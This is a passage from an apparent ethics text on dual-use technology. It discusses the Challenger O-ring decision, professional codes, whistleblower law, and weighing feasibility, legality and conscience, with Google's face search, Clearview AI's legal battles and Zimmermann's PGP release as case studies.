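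These interviews show how some developers reason, but not how common that reasoning is. They also can't establish that modular work causes it, since people who already prefer not to think about users may choose jobs far removed from them.

A newer survey suggests that job hunters often set ethical concerns aside before any employer has divided up the work. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, all from institutions that taught some AI ethics. They asked respondents to explain any conflict between their stated concerns and the companies they had applied to, such as objecting to military work but applying to a company with well-known military contracts. Most respondents ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical issues, and one said they would take "an internship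 from Satan" to avoid homelessness. Many justified such conflicts by saying that they wanted to make money or couldn't avoid unethical workplaces.

The sample was small and unrepresentative. Abdalla and colleagues suspect that people who answer unpaid surveys are more socially engaged than average, so the real figures may be worse. The results are a problem for anyone who relies on individual conscience as the main check on dangerous technology. A company can let each programmer decide whether to take part and still get nearly the same answer from all of them, because they need the job.

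### The engineering hat

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, heard that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. *Challenger* was due to launch the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and rubber stiffens in the cold. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site, asked for a recommendation and said it should be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision", according to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

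That evening Thiokol's engineers presented their data to NASA by telephone. The coldest O-rings on any previous flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had blown past them. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended not launching below that temperature. The evidence was inconclusive, because soot had also got past the O-rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly said the colder flight had been much worse, but he couldn't put a number on the danger. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineering official, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Another NASA manager, Lawrence Mulloy, disputed the reasoning.

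Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol read NASA a handwritten list of reasons for launching. The next morning a seal failed, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

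Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had slipped into trying to show that it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Like the drone engineer advising two different clients, he could change his answer without changing what he believed about the rubber. If a seal had a 1 in 5 chance of failing, for example, no one could show either that the launch was safe or that it would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that five of the seals didn't fail in the cold, so the engineers could never have proved that the seals would fail.

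A change of role makes this kind of switch easier, because managers are also responsible for schedules and for keeping the customer happy. The new role wasn't the only influence, though. Mason testified that the private discussion had brought out test results showing that O-rings with large pieces cut out of them had still sealed. The managers may have sincerely thought this gave them enough margin.

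Boisjoly accepted the division of labour, telling the Commission that managers had a right to take an engineer's advice and then make the decision. But NASA was relying on Thiokol for technical advice, and it received a management decision with technical reasons attached. Hardy would not launch against Thiokol's advice, but Thiokol had changed that advice after hearing that he was appalled by it, so each organisation could feel that the other had taken responsibility.

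The officials with final authority didn't know about the argument because Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, had decided not to tell them. They also didn't know that NASA had restricted launches since July 1985 because of the seals, or that Mulloy had waived the restriction six times in a row. The Commission thought the officials would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

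According to the NASA history *Power to Explore*, the Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan challenged it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that over several years engineers and managers had both come to accept damaged seals as normal, because every flight with damaged seals had come home safely. In her view, managers had not knowingly gambled with lives or broken the rules. Her account explains the six waivers better than a story about ruthless managers. It is less convincing about the last evening, when Thiokol's engineers plainly thought this launch was outside the normal range.

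### Codes of ethics

Professional codes are meant to prevent such failures by giving every engineer a duty that applies whatever their job description. The National Society of Professional Engineers requires its members to put public safety first. If someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life or property, they must tell their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The computing societies' *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* similarly tells engineers to act in the public interest and to disclose dangers they reasonably believe their software poses. According to its preamble, such aspirations can become "high sounding but empty" without details.

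Under the first of these rules, Thiokol's engineers would have had a duty to go over their managers' heads, but the rule doesn't specify whom they should have called at eleven at night. Codes also have little force over people who don't need a licence, including most software developers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) can expel a member for ignoring its code, but that person can keep programming.

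*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading a code of ethics affects decisions. The study gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas, most based on questions programmers had posted online. About half the participants saw the ACM's code and learned that their imaginary employer was built on it. The others learned only that the employer had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma.

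This suggests that reading a code quickly has little effect. It is weaker evidence against codes in general, because the comparison group had also been told that ethics mattered, and a code might work slowly through training or by giving people something to cite when they refuse. Studies in other fields have had mixed results. Nineteen of the students recognised that one dilemma was based on Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests, and none of them would have built it. Students who didn't mention the scandal were more willing to. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but real cases might teach developers more than principles do.

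### Rights to refuse and to report

A duty to refuse is hard to carry out if refusing can get someone fired. American safety law protects workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear that it will kill or seriously injure them and there is no time for an inspection. It doesn't protect a programmer who fears that the product will kill somebody else. Many American states also forbid employers from firing people for refusing to break the law, but that protection doesn't apply when the work is legal.

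In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a doctor at a drug company objected to testing a medicine for children because it contained a lot of saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. The company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued. New Jersey's highest court accepted that a professional code could sometimes protect an employee who refused to violate it, but ruled against her because her objection rested on her own judgement about a medical controversy rather than on a clear public policy.

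German law gives conscience more weight. In 1989 the Federal Labour Court heard the case of doctors who had refused to work on an anti-nausea drug. The drug could help cancer patients, but a company document had also discussed its value for soldiers with radiation sickness in a nuclear war. The court held that an employer must take a serious conflict of conscience into account when it assigns work, although it may dismiss the employee if it has no other work for them. The drone programmer might therefore get a transfer at a large company but little protection at a small one, which is less likely to have another role for her.

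There is little direct evidence on whether such rights change what companies build, and an employer can often give the work to a more willing colleague. Milgram's experiments offer a reason for hope, because only 4 of 40 participants went on to 450 volts when two actors playing fellow teachers refused to continue. If a right to refuse lets one developer object openly, others may follow, which is less likely when a team quietly lets a project die.

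Whistleblower laws protect people who report a danger, whether or not they also refuse to contribute to it. A 2019 European Union directive covers workers who have reasonable grounds to report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety and public health. British law can also protect someone who reports a danger to health or safety when nobody has broken the law. That difference matters for dual-use technology because the worrying product is often legal.

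*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines 216 alleged corporate frauds in the United States. Employees exposed about 17 per cent of them. In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee was named, that person reported losing their job, leaving under pressure or having their duties changed significantly. Employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in healthcare, where the law often lets whistleblowers keep part of the money the government recovers. This suggests that rewards can work where protection alone does not. But fraud leaves documents and victims who have lost money, and a programmer warning about future misuse may be able to point to neither.

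Political support can also protect a whistleblower. Thiokol took away much of McDonald's authority after he testified about *Challenger*, and restored it after members of Congress protested. He then led the redesign of the boosters.

### Putting someone in charge of the whole

Whistleblowing would have been a poor remedy on the night before the launch, because the engineers had only a few hours and no direct way to reach the officials who could stop it. Thompson proposes appointing people to oversee how an organisation makes decisions and making them responsible for finding and correcting weaknesses in its structure. If they fail, it is clear whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the disaster. He admits it is ironic to solve the problem of many hands by involving more people.

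He thinks overseers need both independence and knowledge, which can conflict. People who know an organisation well have usually worked there for years, and they learn about its problems from friends whom they may not want to embarrass.

After *Challenger*, NASA set up a new safety office at its headquarters. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven more astronauts, because foam had damaged its wing during launch. The board that investigated found that the safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money and had little influence. Engineers who wanted photographs of the wing were again expected to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

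An overseer at the drone company would need to hear all four clues about the buyer and have the power to stop the sale. Her salary would have to be independent of the sale, and the sales manager would have to trust her enough to mention the missing flight log.

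## How should the three answers be combined in a real case?

An overseer at the drone company could hear from the engineer, the lawyer and the programmer and still not know how to combine their answers into one decision. She could let a single "no" stop the project, or she could weigh the answers against each other, so that a large benefit can make up for a legal or moral drawback.

### Gates and weighing

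The two methods agree on easy cases but can disagree when a valuable project fails one gate. Suppose an earthquake cuts off a valley across the border, where 300 people will run out of insulin in a week. The company's drones could deliver more insulin, but the export licence will take three weeks. An overseer who uses gates waits for the licence, while one who weighs the answers probably sends the drones without it.

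Using gates can also be more permissive than considering the three answers together. Suppose the overseer is 70 per cent sure of each answer: that the unit will work, that the sale is legal and that taking part is right. If each gate requires only that the answer is more likely than not to be right, the project passes all three. But if the doubts are independent, the chance that all three answers are right is only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Someone who considers the answers together is more likely to notice that at least one is probably wrong.

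One can think of a gate as a weight with no upper limit. Let B be the expected benefit of an illegal project, H its expected harm, and L the weight the overseer gives to breaking the law. If she weighs the answers, she goes ahead only if

B − H > L.

If L is 50, she will break the export rules for an insulin flight where B − H is 80, but not to save a customer some paperwork where B − H is 2. If legality is a gate, L is infinite and no benefit can justify breaking the law. Feasibility affects B, because a unit with a 0.6 chance of working delivers on average 60% of the benefit of one that always works, though it can still do harm when it fails.

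Gates are still worth using, because whoever does the weighing usually wants the project and can easily talk herself into a large B. Gates also let a lawyer or programmer stop a project without understanding the rest of it. And some acts seem wrong to trade against any benefit. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits side constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), though he left open whether people may cross them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". The overseer could sensibly keep a few absolute gates, such as never adapting a unit to follow ambulances, and weigh everything else, with the law counting heavily.

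### Google builds a face search engine and keeps it

A face search engine uses a photograph of a stranger to find other pictures of the same person online. It can help a detective identify a suspect or a stalker identify a woman he saw on a train.

In May 2011 Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, said that technology would soon let someone build a database of everyone's faces, but that Google would not do it, according to Marketplace's *"Too creepy for Google" barrier somehow met* (2011). Later that month he said, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it," according to Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* He thought people could use it in a very bad way as well as a very good one. He also said the system had a 50 per cent chance of identifying someone from a front-on picture if at least 13 photographs of that person were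 online, according to Star Tribune's *In an age of online security breaches and privacy concerns*.

Google had therefore shown that the technology was feasible by building it, and it stopped at the question of whether to participate. The law was a minor obstacle because most American states had no rule requiring consent for face scans, though Illinois had had one since 2008. Conscience may not have been Google's only motive. The critic who quoted Schmidt had little trust in what he said, and regulators in Europe and the United States were already investigating the company.

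If Google had treated participation as a gate, it would have stopped there. Weighing might have led it to look for a safer version, and that December it did offer one. Users of its social network could choose to let the software suggest their names when friends uploaded pictures of them. This kept some of the convenience and gave stalkers much less help. Applying gates only to the original plan does little to help people find such alternatives.

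### Clearview sells one

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded the American company Clearview AI, which copies photographs from public websites and converts each face into numbers that a computer can compare. Hamilton (2026), in the US appeals court ruling *In re: Clearview AI*, notes that a search can reveal a person's relationships, politics and religion as well as their name. Clearview's early customers included private companies such as the department store Macy's. The Austrian privacy group noyb reports that Clearview claims to have collected more than 60 billion photographs.

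Clearview has helped police investigators and at least one defendant. In 2019 American investigators had pictures of a man abusing a child but did not know who he was. A Clearview search found him in the background of someone else's photograph of a bodybuilding show, which led to his arrest. In Florida, a man charged with killing his friend in a car crash insisted that he had been the passenger. His lawyers used Clearview to find the passer-by who had pulled him from the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the case.

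The same tool can put innocent people in jail. Randal Reid, a Georgia resident, spent about six days in jail in 2022 after a sheriff's office relied on a Clearview match. He was accused of thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen recent wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in general. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that police may not arrest someone on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The plaintiff showed that he had not been at the bank when somebody presented the suspicious cheque.

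A huge database makes such mistakes more likely. If a system wrongly matches one person in ten million, a search of a billion people will turn up about 100 wrong matches, even if the culprit is not in the database. Police can reduce this danger by treating a match as a lead to check, as the Kentucky detective's department already required, according to the complaint. Checking matches does not address the other main harm. People may stay away from a protest if they expect police to photograph it and identify everyone there, even if every identification is correct.

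### One database, many laws

No American court has declared Clearview's business illegal as a whole. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit with the American Civil Liberties Union by accepting a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database, except in compliance with the Illinois law on biometric data. A separate class action covered everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. Clearview couldn't afford large damages, so the lawyers agreed on a payment equivalent to 23 per cent of the company's value, or about $52 million in January 2024. Two objectors complained that this would tie the victims' compensation to the growth of the practice they had sued over.

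The appeals court threw out that settlement in July 2026 because nobody had separately represented people living outside four favoured states. Hamilton wrote that the objectors had identified no statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate. The trial judge had noted both the solved crimes and the dangers of excessive surveillance and racial inequity, and the appeals court left elected politicians to weigh them.

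European regulators reached a very different result. noyb puts the combined fines from France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands at roughly €100 million. The Dutch fine was €30.5 million, and the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* reports that it came with four orders to end continuing violations. Fortune (2024) reported that when France fined Clearview in 2022, Ton-That replied that the company had no customers or offices there and was not subject to EU privacy rules. Clearview did not challenge the European decisions in court, and noyb accuses it of ignoring them.

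Britain's regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal ruled the next year that it had no power to do so, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*, Williams, Church and Butler (2025) held that storing people's data for later use can count as monitoring them, even if no human is watching. They also held that the law covers a company whose work is related to monitoring by its clients, so Clearview was not exempt just because foreign police did the monitoring. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge over three days in October 2026, according to Rijo's *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026). If the regulator wins, a tribunal must still decide whether Clearview broke the law, since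 the judges have spent most of the past four years deciding whether the law applies.

Fines have had little effect on Clearview, which has no European assets to seize, so its opponents have turned to its managers. In 2024 the Dutch regulator said it would investigate whether it could fine them personally. According to Tech Monitor, it argued that directors are liable if they know about violations, have the authority to stop them and don't, and so "consciously accept" them. This is close to the standard under which Dutch courts convicted the chemicals trader van Anraat. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who could face jail if it succeeds, particularly if they travel to Europe. The American class action had also named both founders and the company's chief lawyer as defendants. By late 2026 neither European effort had publicly led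 to a penalty. The threat may still matter, because the company can't shield its executives from the risk of arrest in Europe.

This makes legality hard to use as a gate. If a builder must obey every country's law, one repressive government can shut down a newspaper's website worldwide. If only the law at home counts, Clearview can pass the gate while people in Paris and Athens, who never agreed to be in its database, have no say. A better rule gives the most weight to laws that protect the people who bear the risk, as long as those people had some part in making them. Under that rule, Clearview should have given European law heavy weight even if no court could enforce it. The company had a serious argument that British law did not apply to it, since the first tribunal accepted that the regulator had no power to act, but that was a reason to make the argument before European judges as well.

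### PGP and the export rules

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and peace campaigner in Colorado, faced a different conflict with the law. In June 1991 he released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key that decrypts it. Two people can therefore write securely without first meeting to agree on a password.

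Zimmermann hurried because of a bill in the US Senate. Under one clause, makers of communications equipment should ensure that the government could obtain the plain text of messages when the law authorised it. He feared that strong encryption might soon be illegal and wanted people to have it first. According to the journalist Jim Warren, a friend uploaded copies to computers around the country from payphones, moving on after a few minutes at each. The program soon spread abroad, and the Senate clause never became law.

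The release was legally doubtful in two ways. PGP used the RSA encryption method, which was patented in the United States, and Zimmermann had no patent licence. His manual told users that getting one was their responsibility. Exporting encryption this strong also required a munitions licence. Zimmermann had not sent PGP abroad himself, and nobody knew whether putting a program on an American computer that foreigners could reach counted as export. Federal investigators looked into the question from 1993 until January 1996, when prosecutors closed the case without charging him.

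The government had a serious argument. Reading enemy messages had helped the Allies win the Second World War, and American intelligence agencies still depended on intercepting foreign communications. Export controls could not keep strong encryption from everyone for ever, but even a few years' delay would let the agencies keep reading traffic they would otherwise lose. The police were worried too, because a warrant to search a kidnapper's files achieves little if nobody can decrypt them. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told Congress that terrorists were already encrypting their files, including one who had plotted to blow up American airliners over the Pacific. Nobody had elected Zimmermann, also, to decide how much of this ability the country should give up.

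Zimmermann compared email to postcards and encryption to envelopes. Opening paper letters takes work, so a government can do it only to a few people, but computers can search millions of emails with little effort and without anyone noticing. He thought people should have encryption before a bad government came to power, because they might not be able to get it later. Criminals could already find strong encryption, so controls mainly left honest people exposed. He also received letters from human rights workers who used PGP to protect witnesses from their own governments.

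A committee of the US National Research Council, most of whose members had received secret briefings, studied the dispute in 1996 and concluded that wider use of encryption would on balance do more good than harm. It recommended loosening the export controls without abolishing them. Later evidence suggests that the early danger to police was small. American courts began counting encrypted wiretaps in 2001, and until 2012 they reported none that police had been unable to read. But those figures leave out seized computers and foreign intelligence, where the government expected much of the damage. PGP was also hard to use, which limited both the harm and the good it could do. In a 1999 experiment by Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar, only 4 of 12 people managed to sign and encrypt a message correctly within 90 minutes.

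### Breaking a law and testing one

If Zimmermann had treated legality as a strict requirement, the patent alone would probably have stopped him. Instead, he weighed legality against the other two answers and went ahead. The US government relaxed the export rules in 2000, and few democratic governments now think ordinary people should be unable to encrypt their messages. This counts against the idea that illegality always settles the matter, though it doesn't prove he was right in 1991, because the controls were meant to delay the spread of encryption. A law can be unjust, or can have effects lawmakers would not have wanted, as in the insulin case.

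Much depends on whether a builder breaks a clear law or acts where the law is uncertain. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1968 that when the law is uncertain, citizens may follow their own reasonable judgement of what it requires. If everyone obeyed the strictest reading, courts would hear fewer challenges and bad rules would last longer. Zimmermann could apply this argument more easily to the export rules than to the patent.

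Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, tested the same export rules more cautiously. In 1992 he asked the government whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. When it said yes, he sued, arguing that computer code is speech. A trial judge agreed in 1996, as did an appeals panel in 1999. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's ruling to rehear the case, and the government then changed the rules. Bernstein waited years to publish freely, but if he had lost, the government could still have controlled the program's export.

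Zimmermann's release offered no such protection. Protesters who sit in a segregated restaurant can leave if a court rules against them, but nobody can recall a program that thousands of people have copied. A builder who tests a law with an act that can't be undone effectively gets the result they wanted, whatever the court decides. Such an act therefore needs a much stronger justification than a lawsuit does, including a good reason why waiting would do too much harm. The Senate bill gave Zimmermann such a reason, though a weaker one than he thought.

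Such a builder also has a duty to be open with other people. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes civil disobedience as public and conscientious, with a willingness to accept the legal consequences. Zimmermann mostly met this standard, since he published under his own name and stayed in the country while prosecutors decided whether to charge him. Leaving the patent problem to his users was less admirable. Clearview did worse, because it tried to avoid attention until *The New York Times* exposed it in 2020, sold access for profit and did not argue its case in most of the countries that ruled against it. Its founders may have sincerely believed that they were helping to catch criminals, but sincerity doesn't excuse a builder from answering to the people who bear the risk.

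### How one answer changes another

A new design can make a doubtful project legal. In 1994 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which owned the RSA patent, distributed a version of PGP built on code from RSA Data Security, the company with the exclusive licence. This ended the patent dispute for non-commercial users in the United States. When a new state privacy law has required a change, Clearview has either let that state's residents remove themselves from its search results or stopped doing business there.

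The law can also change the design, sometimes for the worse. To satisfy export rules meant to keep foreigners' messages readable, the browser company Netscape sold Americans a version with 128-bit keys and foreigners one with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the stronger version had 2⁸⁸ times as many. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted with the weaker version in eight days. Much web software still supported export-strength encryption long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using it, which left Americans' messages exposed too.

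The legal limits on Clearview are hard to build into its product. To keep a woman out of its search results, the company has to recognise her, so she must send it a photograph of her face. Removing everyone who lives in a particular country is harder, because a picture seldom shows where someone lives. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview told the Court of Appeal an order to delete data could end its business. If that is true, the American product may be incompatible with British law, and no small change to the software would fix this.

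Whether a refusal changes what is feasible depends on who refuses. Google's refusal did not stop Clearview from building a similar engine a few years later. The websites that held the photographs had more power over feasibility, because a face search engine can't work without them. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter told Clearview to stop copying their users' pictures in 2020, when it already had about three billion. Strong technical barriers a few years earlier might have kept the database too small to sell. Zimmermann's release had the opposite effect, making strong encryption available to anyone for free. After that, a law requiring a way in for the police would have been much harder to enforce.

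### Questions at each stage

Because the answers affect one another, a builder has to revisit all three as the project changes. During design, someone building a face search engine can ask whose faces will be in the database without their consent, and whether a narrower tool would bring most of the benefit. Clearview might have offered police a service that searched only for missing children and people with outstanding warrants. It would have helped police solve fewer crimes, but it would also have been far less useful for identifying protesters. If the builder can't explain why the narrower version is inadequate, the broader one is hard to justify.

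Before release, the most important question is whether the builder could take the technology back if they turned out to be wrong. Zimmermann could not, so he needed to ask whether a court could rule first and what people would lose by waiting. He also needed to ask who would be in legal trouble if he had misread the law, because those at risk included users who had never heard of the patent.

Once customers depend on a product, the builder can ask whether they still use it for the purpose that justified the sale. In September 2025 ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, bought Clearview searches for investigations of child exploitation and assaults on officers. By July 2026 the agency also had access to phone location data and many other surveillance tools, according to Cushing and Masnick on the blog Techdirt. Before each renewal or update, Clearview's engineers could ask whether they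 would make the same sale today, given the other tools ICE can now combine with face searches.
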